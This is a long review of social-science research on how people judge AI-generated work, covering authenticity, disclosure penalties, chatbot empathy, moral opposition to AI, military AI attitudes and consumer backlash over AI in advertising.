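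Carroll and O’Connor’s *Comment on “Algorithms and Authenticity” by Arthur S. Jago* summarises Jago’s 2019 findings that people see algorithms as less authentic than humans, mostly because algorithms seem low in moral authenticity. Being true to a type could even count in an algorithm’s favour. People accepted algorithms for analytical work but were less comfortable with them in jobs that seemed to require values and moral principles.

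Carroll and O'Connor, who also worked on the chocolate experiment, find the evidence compelling but note that Jago measured the two kinds of authenticity with improvised scales of only two questions each. They also doubt that fitting a category makes an algorithm acceptable everywhere. A good Thai restaurant fits its category, and its recipes are algorithms of a sort, but Carroll and O'Connor don't expect customers to be comfortable with robots cooking and serving the food.

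Carroll and O'Connor also suggest that Jago's result may have less to do with algorithms than with people attributing values to anything that is or seems human. They wonder what would happen if all the alternatives were algorithms. For example, they suspect that some hurricane forecasting models would seem more authentic than others if people knew how each was developed, although news reports present the models as interchangeable.

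### The people behind the system

Jago, Carroll and Mariana Lin, a writer who had helped create the voice of Apple's Siri, then tested stories of this kind. *Generating authenticity in automated work* (2022) reports their five studies. The first three compared two ways of making an automated system seem authentic: telling people about the humans who created it, and giving it human-like features.

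In a study described by Beyer (2022), participants read about an AI agent called Cyrill, which might design graphic art, help doctors to interpret an X-ray or work as a security guard. Some also read that a famous Stanford computer scientist had developed Cyrill with "a great deal of thought and effort", and saw a photograph of the supposed creator. These participants rated Cyrill's work the most authentic, at 5.18 out of 7. The result held when the researchers called the agent with the origin story just "this AI" and made the comparison agent more human-like. Raj and colleagues likewise found that giving an AI a name and a gender did little to reduce the AI disclosure penalty.

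The origin story mixes several things, since it tells readers that the creator was famous and hardworking as well as human. The fourth study helps to separate these, because prompting people to think about a system's human origins was enough to make it seem more authentic. In another study, participants saw a painting by an algorithm, with or without a short description of the artist behind it. Those who read the description thought the painting was more authentic, would pay more for it, and were more willing to recommend both the painting and the algorithm for an award, but they were no more likely to want it in a university museum.

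The researchers did not define "authentic" for participants, who may have been rating the developer's sincerity without coming to believe that the program had any values. If so, an origin story works by leading people to judge the developer instead of the program.

### Messages from people who use AI

When someone sends a message written by a chatbot, the recipient can judge the sender. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 adults in the United States to imagine an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter from a data analyst or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, each about 230 words long.

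The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions, which differed in what participants learned about how Alex had written the email. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, trustworthiness, intelligence and diligence. Zero in the table is roughly the average rating for that scenario.

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
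| Alex wrote every word alone | 0.39 |
| Alex may have written it, or a chatbot may have | 0.13 |
| A chatbot generated all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

The gap between the human-written and AI-generated conditions is *d* = 1.69, more than six times the gap for enjoyment of the first-person poems. The wording probably explains part of this, since "didn't change or modify the AI-generated text at all" makes Alex sound careless. But the ratings also concern Alex's character, and a reader can think a poem is slightly worse without thinking badly of anyone.

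People who learned nothing about authorship judged Alex just as favourably as those who knew that Alex had written the email alone. The uncertain group lets Zhu and Molnar estimate how much suspicion people have once someone raises the possibility of AI. They assume that an unsure reader averages the two impressions according to how likely each author is:

impression when unsure = (1 − *p*) × impression if human + *p* × impression if AI,

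where *p* is the probability that the reader gives to AI. Putting in 0.13, 0.39 and −0.94 gives a *p* of about 19 percent. The same calculation for the group that learned nothing gives a value just below zero, so those readers seem not to have considered AI at all.

Zhu and Molnar find the 19 percent figure striking because 45.7 percent of their participants had used a chatbot in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message to someone. But that is the share of people who used one at all, and someone who uses a chatbot for one message a fortnight still writes nearly all their messages themselves. Much of that use is also editing, so 19 percent may not be too low for an email written entirely by AI. Participants' failure to consider AI unless prompted is better evidence of naivety.

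*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment, which the researchers ran seven months later with 654 people. The pattern was the same in new scenarios, which included a post about an internship, text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. Participants also estimated how much mental effort the sender had put in and how accurately the text reflected the sender's feelings. These estimates fully accounted for the penalty, but as with other mediation results, a bad impression of the sender could also have lowered them both.

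Molnar reports in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day penalised a sender slightly less when they knew the sender had used a chatbot, but were no more likely to suspect chatbot use when they didn't know. All these messages were hypothetical, however, and participants made no real decisions about hiring a nanny or forgiving a friend.

### Comfort from a chatbot

Some people now go directly to a chatbot for emotional support. In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or an AI, labeled as coming from one or the other. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate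 than expert humans*, people who received correctly labeled replies felt equally heard by the AI and by the human.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told participants that it came from either an AI or a person. People rated the replies labeled as human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Participants who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply found it less empathic. The researchers asked about this suspicion but had not prompted it.

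The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a Stanford study with 272 usable participants and a newer model, found a *d* of 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original. The label clearly affected how much the reply seemed to share the person's feelings and to care, but the difference in how well it seemed to understand them was smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants who suspected that AI had helped with a "human" reply did not rate it reliably lower this time, although the effect may have been missed because the sample was smaller.

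When people can choose between a human and an AI, they still lean towards the human. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, offered participants two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI" and gave them a real reply from whichever they picked. In the first three of four studies, people chose the human deck 57, 58 and 62 percent of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by more than 0.8 points out of 7 in the first two studies and by about 0.2 points in the third, which used human replies that raters had found highly empathic or that trained crisis responders had written.

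Participants also thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, the opposite of what the effort heuristic predicts for a machine that writes in seconds. Perhaps they judged effort from the reply itself, and a hurried human reply looked lazier than a full and attentive one from ChatGPT. Perceived effort was associated with higher ratings for both sources, but more strongly when the source was human, as it was with liking in Bellaiche and colleagues' experiment with pictures.

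Labeling medical advice as AI-generated also lowers some ratings but not others. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants read advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI or a human working with AI. The AI label lowered ratings of empathy (*d* = 0.27) and reliability (*d* = 0.28), but not of how easy the advice was to understand, which readers could judge for themselves. The joint label did as badly as the AI label alone.

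### Admitting it at work

In 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that disclosing AI use reduces trust. In their paper, *The transparency dilemma*, they describe a person's use of AI as a problem of legitimacy, meaning whether others see the behaviour as proper in that setting. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives some of the figures from the experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in all. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 percent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 percent less.

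Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people said they had used it only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. The drop was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear.

Distrust of AI itself can't fully explain this. Glessmer (2025), in notes on the paper, quotes the finding that people trusted a person who disclosed AI use even less than an autonomous AI doing the same task. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to ambiguity about the person's role. Missing effort is not a sufficient explanation either. Students trusted the professor less after hearing about AI grading than after hearing that a teaching assistant had done it, although the professor does less work in both cases.

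*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, breaks legitimacy into typicality (whether this is how people normally do the job), commitment (whether the person is dedicated to it) and authenticity (whether the result reflects the person's own judgment and values). Disclosure lowered these perceptions in sequence, along with trust. If this account is right, part of the loss of trust should fade as AI becomes a normal way of working. Doubts about commitment and authenticity could last longer, since people can still see using AI as a shortcut even when it is common.

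*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found in four experiments with 4,439 participants that people who use AI at work expect others to judge them negatively, and that others do.

All this gives people a reason to keep quiet. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when a third party exposed someone's AI use, so concealment is a gamble. Suppose admitting it costs a consultant 20 points of trust and being caught costs 30. Concealment then loses less trust on average unless the chance of being caught is above two in three. Zhu and Molnar's participants rarely suspected anything, and if clients are like them, the chance will usually be far lower. (Trust isn't the only consideration, of course, since the consultant may have promised to disclose AI use or simply prefer to be honest.)

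### Does the damage spread?

Altay and Gilardi, in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made news headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The label made participants more cautious, but they didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

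In an experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt with 3,861 people, the damage from an AI label was mostly limited to the labeled article. That is reassuring for publishers, but in Schilke and Reimann's marketing experiments, as Glessmer quotes them, trust fell in both the brand and the person who made the content.

The amount of detail in an AI disclosure may affect how readers respond. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), trust and subscriptions fell when a news article carried a detailed account of how AI had contributed, but not when it carried a one-line disclosure. Both versions led readers to check the article's sources more often. Around two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version, which is awkward for editors because providing it reduces subscriptions. More checking could be a benefit if it means that readers are examining the article instead of simply dismissing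 it.

### Where people prefer the machine

The reaction against AI weakens when the task is factual. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This fits Jago's finding that people accept algorithms for analytical work.

The social penalty for using AI also depends on the job. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes an experiment in which 1,006 people assessed candidates for either a manual task, such as handwriting notes, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Participants who didn't use AI were more likely to see AI users as lazy, and rated them as a worse fit for the job, especially a manual one. For the digital task the penalty disappeared, and people thought AI users slightly better suited to it. This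 is a little surprising for personalised emails, given how badly people judged Alex. An employer who wants many emails sent is probably thinking about output, unlike a friend who receives one.

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports a full reversal. Moral compliance here means applying rules that someone else has made, such as a ban on forced labour in a supply chain. Participants read about a company that had appointed either an AI called Evalu8 or one of its executives to check that the company followed its ethical rules. The scenarios also included a financial temptation to cut corners. Participants then rated how likely they were to buy from the company. In the bank scenario, the score also included how appropriate the checker's actions seemed.

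| Company | AI checker (out of 7) | Human checker (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes (259 people) | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| Milk (203 students) | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| T-shirts (193 students) | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| Bank (299 people) | 5.24 | 4.21 |

In the bank study, people thought the AI had weaker ulterior motives than the executive (3.02 versus 4.36 out of 7), and this difference statistically explained part of the AI's advantage. Jago's participants rated algorithms lower because they seemed to lack values of their own, but a compliance checker needs no values beyond the rules, and an AI with no self-interest has no reason to bend them.

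A direct test did not support this explanation. In another study, of 601 participants, Nyilasy and colleagues told some that the checker, whether AI or human, had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. If motives explain the AI's advantage, a bad record for both should have shrunk it. Purchase intentions fell sharply, but the AI's lead was 0.30 points with the bad record and 0.32 without it. The researchers point out that the bad record did not equalise suspected ulterior motives, which remained stronger for the human. But that gap narrowed from 0.75 points to 0.50 without a matching change in the AI's lead.

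Their final experiment asked 302 people whether an AI or a human named Everett would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 46.9 for applying existing rules and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. People were much more open to AI in the first role, but even there the average was close to the midpoint. The AI's clear lead in the earlier studies may depend on the human seeming to have a conflict of interest, since several of those scenarios tied executives' pay to the company's profits. The final study did not involve an executive, though it also asked a different question.

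Of those who considered the enforcement role, 35 percent cited the AI's lack of ulterior motives to explain their answer, compared with 18 percent of those who considered the rule-making role. This reasoning can fail because, even if an AI has nothing to gain, the company that runs it does, and Nyilasy and colleagues note that an employee could use the system for selfish ends.

### When is it reasonable to distrust the sender?

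Zhu and Molnar explain the penalty on Alex with signalling theory, in which a signal is credible to the extent that it is costly to fake. They give the example of a handwritten apology, which takes more time than a text message and so says more about remorse. The reasoning can be put as a rule for updating a belief:

odds of sincerity after the message = odds before × (chance that a sincere person would send it ÷ chance that an insincere person would).

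Suppose 30 percent of grateful friends would write a long personal letter by hand, but only 3 percent of ungrateful ones would. Receiving such a letter multiplies the odds that the friend is grateful by ten. If a chatbot can write an equally warm letter in seconds, perhaps 30 percent of grateful friends and 25 percent of ungrateful ones would send one, and receiving it multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why someone who learns that a chatbot wrote the letter can reasonably withdraw most of the credit they gave the friend for it.

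The rule justifies a lower opinion of the friend than if the letter were handwritten, but it justifies a lower opinion than before the letter arrived only if ungrateful people are more likely than grateful ones to send AI letters. That may be true among close friends, since a few words of one's own would be enough. Zhu and Molnar's experiment can't show whether people overreact, because no group rated Alex without reading a message.

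How much AI use matters depends on what the message is meant to show. A thank-you note is meant to show that the sender has thought about the reader, and a cover letter is partly a sample of the applicant's writing. Having a chatbot write either one entirely undercuts that purpose. Feedback on a marketing project is a mixed case, because the recipient may doubt that the colleague paid attention but can still use a good suggestion.

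Using AI for only part of the writing is harder to object to. Zhu and Molnar cite an earlier study by Glikson and Asscher, in which people found an apology written with AI less sincere and were less likely to forgive. The effect was milder when the AI had only translated the text or corrected its grammar. That seems right, because someone apologising in a second language may need the help to say what they mean. Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls even after AI proofreading, which is harder to justify on grounds of sincerity, since the thoughts are still the writer's own.

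A chatbot's sympathy implies that someone shares the reader's feelings. If chatbots have no feelings, as is commonly believed, readers are right to discount that claim, and the AI label in Rubin and colleagues' studies had its largest negative effect on replies that made it. Readers can still check whether a reply shows an understanding of their situation, and they can take comfort from the words without believing that anyone is behind them.

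For medical advice or a grade, the sender's feelings matter much less than accuracy. Patients and students who expect AI to make more mistakes have a sensible reason to distrust it, but evidence could remove that reason. A student who still objected after seeing that the AI graded more accurately than the professor would be objecting to something else, perhaps to a machine judging people's work at all.

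## When dislike of AI becomes moral opposition

A student who objects even to accurate AI grading might just dislike it, or might think it wrong. Psychologists call the second attitude a *moral conviction*. According to the summary in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), Skitka and colleagues argue that people experience such convictions as matters of objective right and wrong that apply to everyone and are especially important to them. People with moral convictions also tend to be less tolerant of opposing views, less swayed by the majority and more politically active.

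A preference can turn into a conviction, as when somebody who avoids meat because of the taste comes to believe that eating it is wrong. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* describes this process, called moralization, as a neutral attitude gaining emotional intensity and beginning to motivate behaviour. The resulting convictions often make people unwilling to compromise. A company can therefore win over a customer who finds AI illustrations dull by making better ones, but this won't satisfy somebody who thinks making illustrations with AI is wrong.

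### Three hypothetical questions

To identify moral opposition, researchers ask people who oppose a practice whether they would still object under other conditions. *Consequence insensitivity* means objecting even if the practice were shown to be safe and beneficial. *Quantity insensitivity* means objecting however rare the practice is, and *universalism* means thinking it wrong everywhere, even where people accept it.

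The questions work better together than alone. Someone who hates jazz would still dislike it if doctors proved it was healthy, so an ordinary taste can be consequence insensitive. But few people who hate jazz think it is wrong for musicians in New Orleans to play it.

Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues used these tests in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper whose latest version contains four studies. In the first, they measured moral language in American news headlines about AI from 2018 to 2024 (69,890 headlines, according to a summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*). Moral language was about as common for AI as for vaccines and genetically modified food, which both have well-known moral opponents, and it rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. However, headlines reflect how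 journalists write, and moral language can appear in a neutral report about AI ethics.

The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, 6 to 44 percent opposed it outright. Most opponents gave answers that showed consequence insensitivity, quantity insensitivity and universalism. If this was true of at least half the opponents of each use, 22 to 44 percent of the public had moral objections to the least popular use and 3 to 6 percent to the most accepted one.

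Moral opposition to AI may vary by use. An earlier, two-study version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of four uses: AI art, AI companions and legal AI. The fourth was apparently chatbots, which suggests that opposition to an everyday tool is more often based on practical concerns.

Surveys about AI in general also find that most people do not consider it immoral. In Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral*, a survey of 1,000 people in early 2025, 39 percent placed AI at the midpoint of a scale from extremely immoral to extremely moral. Another 36 percent leaned towards immoral, but only 8 percent chose "extremely immoral".

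### One attitude behind many judgments

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also asked whether people judge each use of AI separately. They used a structural equation model to look for unmeasured attitudes, or *latent factors*, that could account for the correlations between people's answers. If people who object to AI art also tend to object to AI lawyers and AI companions, for example, one underlying attitude might explain all three objections, or there might be one attitude about art and another about relationships. A single factor fitted best, and the researchers interpret it as a general moral sentiment about AI.

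It is easier to accept that people have a general attitude to AI than that this attitude is moral, because distrust of technology companies, or a belief that AI rarely works, could also make somebody oppose many uses at once. The researchers infer that the attitude is moral from answers to hypothetical questions, so their interpretation depends on what people meant by those answers.

The researchers also found that people with moral objections usually justified them in practical terms, such as harm or unreliability. In the announcement of his talk, Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), Inzlicht concludes that moralization makes people ignore evidence and treat an empirical question as settled. This resembles the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of moral judgment, which *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* applies to AI. Haidt argues that people usually have a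 fast, emotional intuition first and then look for reasons to defend it, as a lawyer would for a client. In experiments, people have condemned harmless violations of food or sexual taboos without being able to give a clear reason.

The earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* likewise presented the single factor as support for the idea that moral attitudes come first and rationalizations later. But correlations can't show which came first. A person could also start with several practical worries about AI and become a general opponent after years of reading about them.

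### What people may mean when they say they would still object

Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, because saying "I would never accept this" has no consequences, and somebody who has just opposed a practice may feel inconsistent if they give way at the next question. The fourth study partly addresses this problem. In it, the researchers invited earlier participants back 75 or 573 days later for a task in which using AI was to their advantage. Each additional standard deviation of moralization in the original survey was associated with 42 percent less use of AI.

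That is much stronger evidence than a survey answer, since what people say may not match what they do, as Abel's readers showed. But it doesn't show that moral conviction caused the refusals. People who oppose AI probably have less practice with it and expect it to make more mistakes, and either could lead them to work without it.

Some respondents may also doubt the premise. When a survey asks them to suppose that an AI lawyer is safe and beneficial, those who think this could never be true may answer about the AI lawyers they expect to exist. Their objection would then reflect deep distrust of whoever promises safety, and years of good results might change it. Researchers could check by asking people whether they found the premise believable, or by giving them real evidence and seeing who changes their mind.

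Others may accept the premise but object on grounds it does not address. One common complaint about AI art is that companies trained their models on artists' work without permission. Making the pictures safer and more useful would not resolve this complaint, but paying the artists might. People who object for this reason can ignore the benefits of AI art and still respond to facts about how companies make it.

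Authenticity intuitions are also largely insensitive to consequences. A perfect copy of a moon rock has every useful feature of the original, but people still value it less. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI companion's love is fake will not be moved to learn that the companion is harmless. This insensitivity makes sense if the concern is about what something is rather than what it does, and it doesn't by itself show poor reasoning. Most people, for example, would think it wrong to read a friend's diary even if the friend never found out.

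Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, agrees that principled opposition to AI could be reasonable, and asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people come to see things as moral issues.

### Five qualities that predict acceptability

A general attitude explains why the same people object to many uses of AI, but not why the public accepts some uses far more than others. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) studied this second question by asking 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Each person saw 12 uses and ticked any of five descriptions that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each use was, from 1 to 7. About 70 people judged each use.

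Average acceptability ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy. Eriksson and colleagues used a model to predict these averages from the share of people who ticked each description. To avoid testing the model on the data used to fit it, they fitted it to 99 uses, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for all 100. The predictions explained 91.4 percent of the variance in acceptability across uses, compared with 69.6 percent for predictions from risk and benefit alone.

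The table gives the weight of each quality for three kinds of use. "Treatment of AI" covers things people do to an AI, such as thanking, deceiving or deleting it. A weight is the change in acceptability the model predicts if the share of people who tick the description rises from 0% to 100%, with the other four held constant. An asterisk marks weights that could easily be due to chance.

| Kind of use | Risk | Benefit | Dishonesty | Unnaturalness | Reduced accountability |
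|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal uses | −1.04 | +2.72 | −1.16 | −1.59 | −0.11* |
| Organisational uses | −1.64 | +1.05* | −2.27 | −2.62 | −0.99 |
| Treatment of AI | −2.01 | +0.26* | −2.73 | −2.74 | −0.81* |

When the share of people who think an organisation's use of AI is unnatural rises by ten percentage points, its predicted acceptability falls by 0.26 points. The same rise in the share who think it is risky lowers predicted acceptability by 0.16 points. Benefit matters most for personal uses, where the person who decides to use AI is usually the one who gains.

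Thanking an AI assistant shows how the calculation works. The starting value for treatment of AI is 6.44. Nobody called thanking an AI risky, 60 percent saw a benefit, 19 percent found it unnatural, and 1 percent ticked each of the other two descriptions. The result is

6.44 + (0.26 × 0.60) − (2.74 × 0.19) − (2.73 × 0.01) − (0.81 × 0.01) = 6.04,

almost exactly the actual rating. The same formula does badly for being consistently rude to a voice assistant, for which it gives 3.86 when the real average was 2.82. People probably disapprove of rudeness because it is unkind, and none of the five descriptions covers unkindness.

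Of the five concerns, unnaturalness is the most clearly about authenticity, and Eriksson and colleagues connect it with debates about whether AI can be authentic. Ninety-seven percent of people called a romantic relationship with an AI robot unnatural, more than for any other use. Dishonesty is only partly an authenticity concern. It covers passing off AI work as one's own, but people found deliberately training an AI on biased data the most dishonest use, and that is ordinary deception. Reduced accountability is mainly about who answers for a decision, and risk and benefit are about consequences.

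The study doesn't give a separate figure for authenticity. Adding dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability to risk and benefit explains another 21.8 percent of the variance, but part of that comes from accountability and plain deception. However, people often saw little benefit in the uses they called unnatural (a correlation of −0.62), so some of the variance attributed to benefit may come from a feeling that the use is unnatural, or some of the variance attributed to unnaturalness may come from a lack of benefit.

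A more serious problem is that people who already dislike a use may agree with every negative description of it. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by comparing people who found a use acceptable with people who did not. The two groups largely agreed about which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69), moderately agreed about which were more unnatural (0.55), and hardly agreed about which were more beneficial (0.20). This supports the suspicion that many opponents reject the premise when a survey asks them to imagine a beneficial AI.

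The researchers then averaged the two sides' perceptions of each use, so that a use could not look bad merely because more of its raters disliked it. The five qualities now explained 46.6 percent of the variance. This is still a lot, but it is about half the headline figure and slightly below the 50 percent standard they had set in advance for their main test.

The five-quality model and the single general attitude are compatible. Nearly everyone can find a romantic robot less acceptable than an AI scheduler, while some people rate both lower than others do. Eriksson and colleagues found that differences between uses accounted for 36.7 percent of the variance in individual ratings, so differences between people could account for much of the rest.

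People with more experience of AI were more accepting of it (a correlation of 0.22). The same was true of experience with particular uses, including uses by organisations, which people may not have chosen. Experience may make people more accepting, or people who already approve of AI may seek it out or notice it more.

### Learning to object to AI art

Knowing more about how AI works can make people find AI art less ethical. The neuroscientist Ionela Bara describes three experiments, each with 100 participants, in Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* (2026). In the first, people saw 40 landscapes and portraits that the image generator DALL-E 3 had made in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half saw the pictures without any explanation. The other half read a short text explaining that the system learns from a large set of art images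 with descriptions such as the artist's name, and then makes new pictures from written prompts.

People who had read the text found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially when somebody stood to gain money or artistic prestige from them. Bara and the abstract of *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art* agree on the moral effect but differ on aesthetic appeal. Bara writes that it did not change, while the abstract reports that the information reduced it too, at least where money or art status was involved.

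In the second experiment, Bara and colleagues tested whether success would make AI art more acceptable. They told participants that some of the pictures had been exhibited, sold or praised, but this did not improve the moral ratings among people who knew how the system worked.

The third experiment tested for an automatic bias. Participants saw AI-made and human-made Impressionist paintings with labels such as "AI art" and "good", and had to press a button quickly when the picture matched the labels. People who associate AI art with badness should find this harder when "AI art" is paired with "good". Participants showed no strong tendency to link either kind of art with good or bad. They had not been told how AI works.

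Bara concludes that people do not yet have an automatic negative reaction to AI art and that they learn their moral resistance over time. The first experiment is good evidence that information can produce moral objections, because the researchers decided who received it. The claim about first reactions rests on a null result from 100 people, and the button task measured associations with "good" and "bad" in general, which may miss a feeling that something is unfair. Participants also learned the information in a minute or two, and the researchers did not follow them over time.

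The finding also needn't conflict with Haidt's account. The text mentioned artists' names twice, and readers may have understood that the system imitates people who never agreed to it. They could have had an immediate intuition that this is unfair, but only after learning about it. If so, their objection depends on a claim about training data that people can check, and it is more specific than a general feeling that AI is wrong.

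### Killer robots and other military AI

Weapons that kill without human control are among the uses of AI that people are most likely to oppose on principle. If such objections spread easily to other uses, people who reject these weapons should also be suspicious of other military AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026) tested this with 9,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU countries.

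They measured principled opposition by agreement with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how appropriate six military uses of AI were. Three were non-lethal, including finding supply routes in satellite images and recommending evacuation routes. The three lethal uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

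People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones. The defence system that acts alone was the least popular of the six everywhere, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

Principled opposition hardly predicted people's views of military AI overall. The researchers held constant other attitudes, such as how beneficial people think AI is and how willing they are to use military force. On a scale that makes the predictors comparable, the effect of principled opposition on the average of all six ratings was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect was −0.08 for the three lethal uses together, −0.17 for the system that kills without human intervention, and 0.04 for the non-lethal uses. So people who object to autonomous killing mostly don't extend that objection to other military uses, and many accept an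 army using AI to plan an evacuation.

The belief that AI benefits society was by far the best predictor of support for military AI, at 0.63 for all six uses and 0.74 for the autonomous defence system. People more willing to use military force were also more supportive. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw greater risks in AI supported military AI slightly more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their country to have a powerful technology that its rivals are developing, or may see AI as important in both good and bad ways.

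These results support part of the argument in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. A general belief about AI does carry over from civilian life to weapons, but here that belief is about AI's benefits, while the moral objection extends little beyond its original target. The survey had no question about whether AI itself is wrong. Someone who thinks it is would probably also see few benefits in it, so holding perceived benefits constant could hide part of that conviction's influence.

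The test may also understate opposition to killer robots, because the survey described a defensive system and Jungherr and colleagues expect a stronger reaction to an offensive one. Their three statements leave out people whose objection depends on results, such as someone who would accept an autonomous weapon if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

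## From backlash to labelling laws

Companies meet opposition to AI mainly through their customers, who can complain, buy elsewhere or accuse a brand of lying.

### What critics objected to

In November 2026, viewers accused the fashion house Dior of secretly using AI in an animated holiday advertisement by the French director Sylvain Chomet. Dior's creative director, Jonathan Anderson, had described the film as "all hand-drawn using techniques that go back to the 1940s". In *Sylvain Chomet’s Dior Ad Faces AI Accusations And We Apologize*, published on the animation site Cartoon Brew, Lang (2026) pointed to suspicious details such as the hands.

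A day later, Lang (2026) reported in *Chomet Denies AI Use In Dior Ad, Cites 'Automated Interpolation'* that Chomet and his producer, Aton Soumache, had denied the accusation. Soumache said that 20 artists, six of them animators, had worked on the film for seven months, but that the production had also used an automated interpolation system "for a very small part of the process".

Interpolation software fills in the frames between existing drawings. Only some of these tools use AI to generate the new frames, and neither man named the software. As Lang points out, "a very small part" could refer to the finished frames, the number of shots or the production schedule. Dior's claim could therefore be anything from a slight exaggeration to a serious falsehood.

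The brand strategist Anu Lingala argues that commenters were angry mainly because Dior might have deceived them (Lingala (2026), in *How to deal with humanwashing?*). Her evidence is comment sections, which overrepresent people who feel strongly, but it is useful to distinguish anger at deception from objections to the use of AI. The two are still hard to separate. Hardly anyone would have minded a false claim about which brand of pencil Chomet used. People who resent a lie about AI must already care whether a person did the drawing, so their anger at the deception rests partly on an authenticity intuition.

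Lingala also describes a dispute over the clothing company J.Crew, which posted AI-generated images on Instagram that imitated its own vintage catalogues. The newsletter Blackbird Spyplane exposed the images as AI-generated and accused the company of using AI "to counterfeit their own vibes". The images were inauthentic in their origin, since they seemed to come from J.Crew's past. A new photograph staged to look old might have drawn some of the same criticism.

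The makers of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", were open about what she was when they presented her in September 2025, but the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, still objected. It said that the program behind her had learned from performers' work without permission or payment, that she threatened actors' livelihoods, and that she had no life experience or emotion to draw on. A licensing deal could address the first complaint and job guarantees the second, but neither would address the third, which is the one authenticity intuitions best explain.

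Poor quality is a common complaint about AI work too, but at Dior the odd hands mattered mostly as evidence that AI had been used. If an animator fixed the hands, that would satisfy viewers who dislike bad drawing, but not those who took the hands as a sign of AI.

### What buyers say and what they do

At the Cannes Lions advertising festival in 2026, the Harris Poll presented research on how consumers see AI in advertising. According to *Poll finds AI labels can undercut trust in advertising* (2026), 78 percent of respondents thought AI made ads feel less authentic, and 73 percent said they would trust an ad less if they suspected AI had made it. Sixty-three percent said they would be less likely to buy from a brand that used AI heavily in its marketing.

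Despite the headline, the trust question was about suspicion, not labels. The answer "less likely" covers both a customer whose chance of buying falls from 50 to 49 percent and one who would never buy again. The questions also mentioned AI, which shoppers might not otherwise have thought about.

Experiments can at least compare people who see a label with people who don't. Nordqvist (2026), *AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments*, summarises three such experiments that Han Chen, Shuaifang Liu and their co-authors reported in the *British Food Journal*. People who saw a food image labelled as AI-generated said they were less likely to buy the food. They also thought the image was less authentic and had taken less effort to make, and they expected the food to taste worse. The label had a larger negative effect when the food carried a higher price premium.

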